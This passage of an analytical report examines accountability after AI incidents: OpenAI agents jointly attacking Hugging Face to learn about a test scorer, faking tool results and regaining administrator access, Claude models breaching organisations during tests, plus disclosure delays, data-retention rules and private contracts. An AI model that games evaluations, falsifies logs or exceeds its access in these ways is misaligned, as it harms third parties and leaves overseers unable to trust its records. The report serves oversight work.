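The outside work found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also differed from OpenAI's account of the motive, which describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer, so better protection for answer keys would not have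 removed the motive.

OpenAI was able to look further back for causes. It reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that probing of out-of-bounds systems had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, because the training sometimes rewarded it. The outside investigators did not examine training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of its role.

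The investigation also shows how much a conclusion can depend on who selects the data. On their first visits, the outside investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether the agents that had written them were in the set. Most of the agents that had written attack messages were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that agents in the set had written roughly 30 per cent of the attack messages. It then supplied a broader set, which the investigators believe includes agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Any assessor who receives a selection of records can run the same kind of check if they have a second record to sample from.

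An incident log can also contain false entries, and agents made some in this case. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked, all in small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs accurately recorded false results. The outsiders found no sign that agents had altered old transcripts, but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access. A log is much stronger evidence if the software also keeps a copy where no agent can reach it.

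Both outside parties had trouble using AI models to analyse the attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines. The investigators at OpenAI met similar blocks until the company lifted them. They then had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. They found that it made errors and described other agents' conduct too charitably, and they list this among the limits of their work.

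OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except the scope and general terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text indicates it. METR thinks a full inquiry would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and test whether the planned fixes address them, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

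The published accounts have changed since July. OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that Astra was not involved. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes do not mean public reporting has failed, because a dated correction, unlike a silent edit, preserves evidence of what an organisation knew and when.

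### From event to notice

The delay between an incident and the affected party or the public learning of it has two parts: the time before the developer discovers the incident, and the time when the developer knows about it but has not disclosed it. The table gives the dates for four cases.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July | 9 days to the victim, 10 to the public |
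| Agents' earlier misuse of Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Unclear | Public by 26 August | At most 92 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Public on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

Nearly all the delay in the Hugging Face attack came before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Hugging Face was faster at the start, cutting the agents off about two days after they first entered its production systems.

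In a separate episode on 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face during unrelated research. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack. Because the episode involved another company's platform, an assessor should still ask when OpenAI staff first saw it and when they told Hugging Face.

Anthropic's delay followed a similar pattern but was much longer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while using, a third party's test environment and then entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so at most nine days passed between discovery and publication. Until then, the evidence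 was in transcripts that nobody had searched for this purpose. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

In the Medicare case, which concerns a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government went 84 days without knowing that someone had entered one of its systems. That total doesn't show whether the developer learned of the entry in June and kept quiet, which would be a failure of honesty, or learned of it on 10 September and told the government immediately, which would be a failure of monitoring. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would catch only the failure of honesty. An assessor needs the internal ticket, because it should show when staff knew.

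Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Such a table includes only incidents that somebody has found, and a thorough search tends to find old ones. Anthropic's record shows a gap of three months or more because it had kept its transcripts and went through them. A company that had deleted its transcripts, or never opened them, would have no gap to report. The measure also starts with the intrusion, so it leaves out the 14 days between the judgement of 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had its clearest chance to prevent the attack. A fast notice can also be incomplete. Hugging Face gave notice five days after the attack began, but could not say who was responsible.

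On 19 July OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin to stop the test runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Agents extended their access in the meantime. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. It expects the teams on call for the most serious alerts to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but on 27 June an alert reached people who then decided to let the test continue. The more important changes are therefore the presumption in favour of pausing and OpenAI's plan to settle who may stop work, who notifies affected parties and who approves a restart.

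### Near misses and the cost of candour

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The takeover of OpenAI's server would have been one if nothing had followed the repairs of early July, and few outsiders would have heard of it. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the server's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, but a company can report a flaw without publishing how it found it. The public knows about the notes in May and the alert in June because a worse incident led OpenAI to search its earlier records. There may be other such incidents, since Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The group also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier failures.

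Near misses stay private partly because they have no victim to disclose them, and partly because each one looks minor at the time. An assessor can ask for alerts that staff investigated and closed without stopping anything, which would have included the 27 June alert. OpenAI's planned escalation rules will cover attempts to get past a boundary, whether or not they succeed. If staff follow the rules, the company will have a regular record of near misses, though it has not promised to publish that record.

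Developers have a serious objection to publishing more, which is that candid companies attract more criticism. The most damaging statement about OpenAI in this affair, that stopping the evaluation "was not required", comes from OpenAI's own report. Not For Private Gain cites it to argue that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. Had OpenAI left June out of its report, it would have avoided that criticism. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they admit that this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been more critical.

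In July, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records and make a disclosure of its own. Anthropic then urged other developers to search theirs. This is modest evidence that disclosure leads to more disclosure, because OpenAI's victim had already gone public and Anthropic acted while the subject was in the news. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

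The objection is strongest against simple counts of incidents. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had entered someone else's systems, four of them involving the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500. The number of runs reviewed matters as much as the number of incidents, because it shows how widely Anthropic looked. A developer that has disclosed no incidents and published no such review may have had none, or may never have checked. A clean record deserves no credit if the developer never searched for incidents, so a comparison of developers should start with how many runs each has reviewed, from which months and by what method.

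## Rules on keeping data, and the exceptions to them

Anthropic found its April test incidents in July because it still had the transcripts. The success of such a search depends on earlier rules on keeping data, usually set for reasons of cost, privacy or law.

"Retention" can mean how long a developer keeps customers' prompts and its models' answers, or how long it keeps its own emails, tickets, test transcripts and server logs. Customer data can reveal how people misuse a model, while the company's own records can reveal what staff knew and did about it. A retention exception is a recorded departure from the normal rule, and it changes what anyone can check later. For example, a bank may persuade a developer to keep nothing, or a court may order it to keep everything.

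### Why some misuse shows only across many requests

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning the answers. Safety software can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't analyze the request later alongside others.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. This is hard to detect one request at a time. To use invented figures, if safety software flagged 1 per cent of innocent requests and 10 per cent of the attacker's, a single flag would mean little, because innocent customers send far more requests than attackers do. But over 300 requests, an innocent customer would collect about 3 flags and the attacker about 30.

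Even for ZDR customers, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort requests into harmless and harmful. Without keeping the prompts, it could therefore still count an account's flags and notice when they reach 30, but it could not reread what the account had asked.

Misuse is harder to detect under ZDR when no single request looks suspicious. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask both questions for good reasons. The questions suggest an attack only when a person or program can compare them.

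Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a thief using a bank's account may send requests that look ordinary individually and stand out only against the bank's usual traffic. Anthropic reports that it has seen this kind of misuse. When staff learn of a new attack method, stored data also lets them search last month's traffic for it.

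These arguments support keeping data for some time, but they don't establish how long. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that detection requires exactly 30 days. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps would defeat a 30-day window. Anthropic's internal report on data retention, completed by April 2026, may contain the reasoning behind the 30-day figure. It would also show whether the company had considered letting customers hold the data before telling them that Anthropic would hold it.

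### Anthropic's rule for Mythos-class models

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company's ordinary rule in November 2025 was to delete API customers' prompts and answers within 30 days. It could keep them longer to enforce its usage policy or obey the law, and it could agree with a customer on zero data retention (ZDR).

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic removed the zero data retention (ZDR) option for its strongest models. It had released Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners only, and Claude Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model but has more safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic calls these and later models of similar ability "covered models". Customers with ZDR could keep using older models on their existing terms, but they had to switch retention on to use a covered model, even through another company's cloud service.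 *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes this as a forced exception to some businesses' existing ZDR contracts.

Anthropic enforces the rule through its API, which rejects requests for Fable 5 from any organisation that has not enabled retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A customer can confine retention to one workspace and keep zero data retention (ZDR) everywhere else.

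Customers could also easily miss a change in the wording. The old rule required deletion *within* 30 days, but for covered models Anthropic now keeps data for *at least* 30 days, according to its *Covered Models*. At the launch, the company promised deletion after 30 days "in almost all cases". The exceptions are data that its automated systems have flagged and data that the law requires it to keep. Anthropic may store flagged conversations for up to two years, including those of ZDR customers, so "zero" retention describes the normal case but not the conversations that an investigator would most want to see.

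Along with the rule, Anthropic limited its own staff's access to the retained conversations. By default, nobody at the company can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. An assessor could compare that log with the list of flags to see how many flags a person had looked at, how soon, and whether anyone had opened conversations without a flag.

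It is harder to establish where the data was kept. AWS's *Data retention*, written in June for Amazon's cloud customers, said that AWS would share prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days. Anthropic's later text says the retained data stays inside AWS. The arrangement may have changed over the summer, or "share" may have meant giving Anthropic access on request. A customer that had promised its clients that no new company would hold their data would have needed to know which. The contract between Amazon and Anthropic should show which explanation is correct.

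#### Resistance and retreat

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because retention would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic had introduced the rule for safety, but it left the public without an independent measurement of the model.

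The rule also had supporters. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe in favour of it. This is evidence that some large customers accepted the rule, but not that most did, because companies choose which customers to quote. Anthropic did not extend the requirement to the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, but the complaints continued.

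Anthropic published the risk report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, the company said it expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Developers rarely acknowledge in writing that they are accepting a commercial sacrifice for safety, and Anthropic did so before anyone outside knew how the dispute would end.

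Five days later OpenAI reaffirmed ZDR for its own strongest models. On 1 September, 18 days after the risk report, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It also offered ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to eligible customers until EFS was ready.

Work on EFS very probably began before OpenAI's post. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers contributed to the design, and Help Net Security adds that eight members of a group representing large banks and other systemically important firms had worked on it for months. EFS also keeps the ability to compare requests over time, which Anthropic had called essential. Both points weigh against the conclusion that Anthropic simply gave up a safety measure when a rival undercut it.

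Under the temporary ZDR offer, eligible customers could use Fable models with neither 30-day retention nor EFS, the system that was to replace it. This lasted at least 83 days, from 1 September until Anthropic began to release EFS, on 23 November at the earliest. Anthropic continued to apply its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to this traffic. It limited the offer to customers' own internal business applications, excluded the Mythos models and kept the right to withdraw the arrangement. These conditions reduce the risk considerably, since outsiders cannot normally reach a customer's internal tools. They do less against stolen credentials, which Anthropic had given as a reason for retention.

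#### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS the 30-day requirement remains, but the customer stores the data in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations involved and decides how to respond. Metz reports these details in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, citing Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Turow said it would not be able to see the related data.

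Anthropic's September announcement described the flags as going directly to customers and did not mention an alert to Anthropic. The November account is better for safety, because a company that receives alerts can at least notice that one customer gets them every day. The September announcement also describes customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as options that a customer can turn on separately, so "uses EFS" could describe quite different arrangements. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access.

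It is still unclear how long a period of traffic the software compares. Turow spoke of occasional 15-minute scans, which probably refers to how long each scan runs. If each scan covered only 15 minutes of traffic, it would miss nearly everything that the 30 days of storage are meant to catch. An assessor could settle this with one page of technical documentation.

### OpenAI's zero-retention offer

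OpenAI also keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, but approved business customers can have their content excluded. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering this exclusion for its most capable models. It also announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

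With Private Safety Processing, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems examine related conversations together. When they find a risk, they send OpenAI a narrow signal that gives the type of activity, which OpenAI uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look at its own data and choose to share some of it in an appeal. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possibly showing child sexual abuse for human review, because the law requires it to report them.

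Both companies thus ended up with nearly the same design, although they presented themselves as opponents in August. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said at the time that they differed over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold only the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) ("OpenAI adds an AI safety layer that detects misuse without keeping business data") also cites Gogia's point that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. On this view, ZDR with pattern detection still requires someone to keep information, and the supplier's promise concerns who keeps it.

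OpenAI's promise also has more exceptions than its August post suggests. OpenAI's current developer terms allow it to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after written notice. It can do this in two ways. Under "Private Retention", it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes human review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it may impose when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

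This power is sensible, because a company with strong reason to suspect a customer of preparing an attack needs to be able to look at that customer's data. But it means that OpenAI's ZDR depends on OpenAI's continuing consent, just as Anthropic's ZDR depends on Anthropic's. OpenAI gives written notice of every withdrawal, so it could publish the number of notices without naming any customer.

### What a register of exceptions would show

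A register of exceptions lists every departure from the normal retention rule, with enough detail for someone else to judge whether each was reasonable. The table shows what is public about two kinds of exception, one in which Anthropic keeps less data than its rule requires and one in which OpenAI keeps more than the customer had agreed to.

| Entry in the register | Anthropic's temporary ZDR on Fable models | OpenAI's withdrawal of ZDR from a customer |
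|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | "Eligible" organisations, no public list | Specific customers, no public list |
| Who approves it | Anthropic, sometimes through a cloud provider; no named role | OpenAI; no named role |
| Grounds | Privacy or regulatory duties that make retention difficult | Severe risk for Safety Retention; no stated test for Private Retention |
| Monitoring | Real-time classifiers and account enforcement | Retained content, with human review of flagged content under Safety Retention |
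| End | When EFS is ready for the customer; no fixed date | No stated end |

A register would be most useful for showing how large the exception is. If temporary ZDR covers 2 per cent of Fable traffic, Anthropic's rule is largely intact, but at 60 per cent the rule applies mainly to customers too small to negotiate. The grounds for each exception would also matter, because the public description of eligibility does not make clear how strictly Anthropic distinguishes a hospital that cites its duties to patients from a software company that threatened to move to a competitor. One entry in the register could represent hundreds of organisations, since certain products built on Claude can pass the ZDR option on to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

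The name of the person who approved an exception would show which part of the company was in charge. If the sales team granted exceptions and told the safety team afterwards, the safety team was not making the decision. Approval dates that cluster at the end of a financial quarter would suggest pressure to close deals, though large contracts are often signed then anyway.

Part of such a register already exists as computer settings. AWS and the model's provider decide together whether an account gets ZDR access for a given model, and an approved account shows "none" among the model's allowed retention modes. AWS could easily export a list of those accounts. The settings show who has an exception and for which model, but somebody would have to add the reasons from emails and contracts.

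Anthropic called data retention essential in August and waived it for some customers in September. It may have to disclose something about the waiver anyway, because it has promised to report noteworthy departures from its risk reports, and it would struggle to argue that the waiver was not noteworthy. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

### Safety against customers' privacy

The case for retention rests largely on the interests of people outside the contract. A hospital that loses its systems to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the attacker's ZDR terms. Real-time checks will miss some attacks, and logs may then be the only way to learn how an attack worked and who else was targeted. Retention also helps with agents that behave destructively without anyone intending it, because their actions are spread over long tasks.

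The customers' case is stronger than a general wish for privacy because many of them have duties to other people. Lawyers hold privileged documents, banks hold non-public information about companies, and drug makers hold safety reports, all under rules about who may read them. If a new company stores such material, customers have to name it in contracts and in notices to clients. Stored data can also leak, and a court can demand it. Customers also have reason to worry about the developers' discretion, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed the exact criteria it uses to judge a conversation unsafe, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

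Customer-held storage addresses most of the customers' objections. Regulated firms already have staff cleared to read the material, and they were asking for a different reviewer rather than no review. Some privacy concern remains because the developer's software must decrypt the data to scan it, so the developer can promise only that its employees can't see the data, not that its systems can't. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing a stronger protection called private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them.

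Detection of misuse may be about as good as under Anthropic's June rule if the scans look far enough back, but investigation is likely to be worse. Help Net Security stresses that the customer now has to provide staff to review alerts. A small firm may let unreviewed alerts accumulate, and a customer whose own managers are behind the misuse will not investigate them. The developer sees that an alert occurred but cannot tell a false alarm from an attack unless the customer shares the evidence. It may also struggle to compare content across customers, which is how it would recognise one group of attackers using ten stolen accounts.

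Outside assessors lose the most from the new design. Under central retention, they could ask Anthropic for a sample of conversations that its software had not flagged, have cleared experts read them, and estimate how many attacks the software missed. Under EFS, the same study needs the consent of every customer in the sample. The new design still seems a reasonable trade for regulated firms, provided that the developers allow independent testing of the detection software. Neither developer had published an independent audit by early September. OpenAI now refers customers to a useful technical white paper on its system, but the company wrote it itself.

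### The developer's own documents and logs

Far less is public about how long developers keep their own records. Like other companies, they delete much of their internal material automatically. Chat programs can erase messages after a set number of days, and servers overwrite old logs when the disk is full. Deletion reduces storage costs and limits what an intruder can steal, and privacy law in many countries discourages keeping personal data without a purpose. A less respectable reason for deleting messages is to keep embarrassing ones out of court.

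A retention period that suits ordinary office work can be much too short for safety. A 60-day limit, for example, would have erased the April transcripts before Anthropic searched them in July, and the agents' first notes at OpenAI before anyone there connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports also need older data. A report may appear six months after the last one, and reviewers then have about a month, so Anthropic would have to keep test data for at least seven months for them to check results from the whole period. Apart from the legal duty to keep unredacted versions of certain published documents, the developers' public safety policies give assessors little idea how long developers will keep the evidence behind a claim.

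#### The server that OpenAI rebuilt

AI agents can also leave records in places that no retention schedule covers. The agents' message board at OpenAI was one such place, and it disappeared from the working server when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July 2026.

Rebuilding the server was sensible for security, since nobody should keep running a server that an intruder has controlled. But the leaders did not yet know about the board, so they could have unknowingly destroyed the best evidence of how the agents had coordinated. Responders had preserved the server's storage before the rebuild, so a copy should still exist.

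An assessor should ask when responders made that copy, whether it is complete and who has had access to it. The case also suggests a simple precaution: before developers wipe a system that agents have used, they should copy it, even if no one has found anything interesting on it, because the people who decide to wipe a system often know the least about what the agents left there.

#### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

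A legal hold is a duty to stop deleting records that may be needed in a lawsuit or investigation. In US federal courts the duty begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The company's lawyers then tell staff what to keep, and engineers turn off automatic deletion for those records.

The best-known hold on an AI developer came from the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The news organisations in the case argued that deleted conversations might show people using ChatGPT to obtain their articles. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to users outside the dispute.

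Both sides had a point. For more than four months, the order, issued in a copyright lawsuit, determined how long OpenAI kept a large part of the world's conversations with its chatbot. In October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations, with effect from 26 September, but logs already saved under the order remained available for the case.

ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data. This is one of the most practical arguments for ZDR, since a court cannot order a company to preserve data it does not have. Customer-held storage is less simple, because under EFS the data exists for 30 days in the customer's account. US courts can require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a developer without the keys would argue that it has none of these. The court could seek the data from the customer instead. *Comparing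 OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither developer has addressed whether such logs could be obtained in a suit against the AI company.

#### The deleted book datasets

Authors suing OpenAI have raised a different kind of preservation dispute, over why the company deleted two datasets of books in 2022, before their suits began. OpenAI had obtained the datasets from Library Genesis, a site that distributes pirated copies. It may have deleted them because it no longer used them. But if it deleted them because staff believed that having them was illegal, the deletion could help the authors prove that OpenAI knowingly infringed copyright, which would allow much higher damages.

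OpenAI first said it had deleted the data because the data was not being used. It later withdrew that statement and argued that its reasons for the deletion were confidential communications with its lawyers. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, finding that it could not offer an innocent reason and then claim confidentiality for the evidence about that reason. The order did not decide why OpenAI deleted the data. OpenAI disagreed with the order and said it would appeal.

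The datasets in the dispute are gone, but discussions about deleting them survived and may now matter more than the datasets would have. A developer that deletes test data or an early draft of a risk report should therefore record what it deleted, when, under which rule and on whose authority, because a short note made at the time is far more convincing than an explanation lawyers prepare three years later.

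### What a missing record can prove

When a record is missing, people tend to suspect that someone destroyed it. That suspicion is less justified the more likely the record was to be missing anyway. If a company deletes all chat messages after 90 days and an assessor asks for a conversation from six months ago, the conversation will almost certainly be gone whether or not it was damaging, so its absence is almost no evidence of motive.

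Missing board minutes are more suspicious when the company normally keeps them for seven years. Suppose an honest company loses a given set of minutes 2 per cent of the time, and a company with something to hide removes them half the time. The minutes are then 25 times as likely to be missing if the company is hiding something than if it is honest. An assessor who had put the chance of concealment at 5 per cent should raise that to about 57 per cent. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but they illustrate why the same gap can be trivial in one archive and alarming in another. Suspicion should also rise if one message is missing from an otherwise complete thread, if someone deleted it by hand, or if the deletion came after a legal hold began.

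US courts apply a similar distinction. If a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records it should have kept, and they are lost and cannot be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

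A missing log can prove carelessness, and an assessor can report carelessness with confidence while leaving the question of intent open. If a developer cannot produce the log of a test on which it based a release, it did not keep that log safely, whatever the reason. If it also can't tell whether the log expired on schedule, disappeared in a server rebuild or never existed, it has failed to keep track of its records. Without the log, nobody, including the developer's own staff, can check the test result behind the developer's safety claims.

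## Side letters and other private contracts

A signed contract is less likely to disappear than a test log because each party keeps a copy. But outsiders may never learn that the contract exists. Frontier AI developers depend on a few investors, cloud companies and large customers. A private promise to one of them can give executives a reason to release a model early or relax a safeguard.

### How a side letter works

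A side letter changes the effect of a main contract for one party. Suppose the main contract gives every large customer access to a new model once the company has finished its safety review, and a side letter promises one customer access by 15 March. If the side letter says it prevails in a conflict, that customer can insist on 15 March even if the review is unfinished. An assessor who had read only the main contract would think the customer had to wait for the review. If the main contract prevailed instead, the date would be little more than a target.

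A side letter's force also depends on whether the parties signed it before or after the main contract. Many contracts include an entire-agreement clause, which cancels earlier promises left out of the text. An earlier side letter may then have no force, while a later one may override the contract.

A side letter can make a developer's safety framework expensive to follow, although it cannot repeal the framework. A customer can usually sue a developer for breaking a contract, but not for breaking the developer's safety policy. If the two conflict, the developer therefore has a financial reason to keep the contract.

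| Term | What the other party gets | Possible effect on safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Information or observer right | Internal reports, or a seat at board meetings without a vote | An investor sees safety findings that the public does not, and can press executives about them |
| Conversion deadline | Notes or shares that change form, or fall due, by a set date | Executives want a successful launch before that date |
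| Exclusivity | The sole right to host or sell a model for a time | The developer cannot easily move to a more secure supplier |
| Release or compute milestone | The right to hold back money until the developer launches a model or reaches a set amount of computing capacity | A delay for more tests also delays the money |
| Access to unreleased models | Use of a model before its public launch | People outside the company use the model before its tests are complete |
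| Usage-policy exception | Permission for a use that the public policy forbids | The public policy gives a false picture of what customers do with the model |

All these terms have ordinary commercial uses, and some can improve safety. An observer may press the board for more caution, and outside testers need early access to find problems before release. Whether a term is more likely to help or harm safety depends on its details. In November 2024, for example, Amazon announced that customers of its cloud business, AWS, would be able to fine-tune each new Claude model before anyone else. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data, can weaken the model's safeguards. An assessor would want to know whether Anthropic had tested for that before the promised access began.

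### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches or exceeds people across most tasks. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements.

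OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Anyone who read both documents would have concluded that Microsoft's rights lasted until AI met the Charter's definition of AGI.

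In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a different definition. Under the companies' undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors put that total at about $100 billion. The agreement was not strictly a side letter, because it was between the two main parties. It had a similar effect, though, because outsiders could not see that the contract defined AGI differently from the public definition.

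The two tests can conflict. A model that outperformed people at most work but cost too much to run at a profit would be AGI under the Charter but not under the contract. A very popular coding assistant might pass the profit test without being able to do most jobs. Even the profit test was open to dispute, because it depended on what OpenAI's systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

The profit test also changes the apparent purpose of the clause, which looks like a limit on commercial control of a very powerful technology under the Charter's definition. Under the contract, that limit could not apply until OpenAI's systems were capable of generating enough profit to pay the early investors everything they could claim. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI, and OpenAI gave no hint of it in its public statements.

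The second definition has a reasonable explanation. As Willison points out, a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's, and accountants can measure profit more easily than "most economically valuable work". This doesn't explain why the companies kept the definition secret, since they could have published the test and withheld the prices and percentages in the rest of the agreement.

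No public evidence shows that the profit test changed a safety decision, but it may have affected what people wrote. While the clause was in force, an internal report that described a model as better than people at most work could have become evidence in a dispute over Microsoft's rights. Assessors who read OpenAI's capability reports from those years should therefore check whether lawyers edited the general conclusions, and compare those conclusions with the raw results.

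In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was sensible, because OpenAI could gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same". The passages Willison quotes from the two announcements do not include that definition, so they do not show whether the panel would have assessed profits or the AI's abilities.

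The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause has ended, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The phrase is very strong evidence that the clause no longer applies to the payments, because it describes them directly. The evidence for the licence is its fixed end date and the absence of any mention of AGI. These also suggest that the clause has ended, but they are weaker evidence than the amended contract would be.

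### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

OpenAI was still a private company in February 2026 and did not have to publish its contracts. Amazon is publicly traded, so it reports major deals to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many of OpenAI's terms became public through Amazon when the two companies announced an investment of up to $50 billion, on the same day as the February statement about Microsoft.

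Bishop reports in *Filings* that Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of preferred stock by 31 March and another $35 billion later. Amazon can buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but two events oblige it to buy them. One is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which it has five business days to buy them all. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event.

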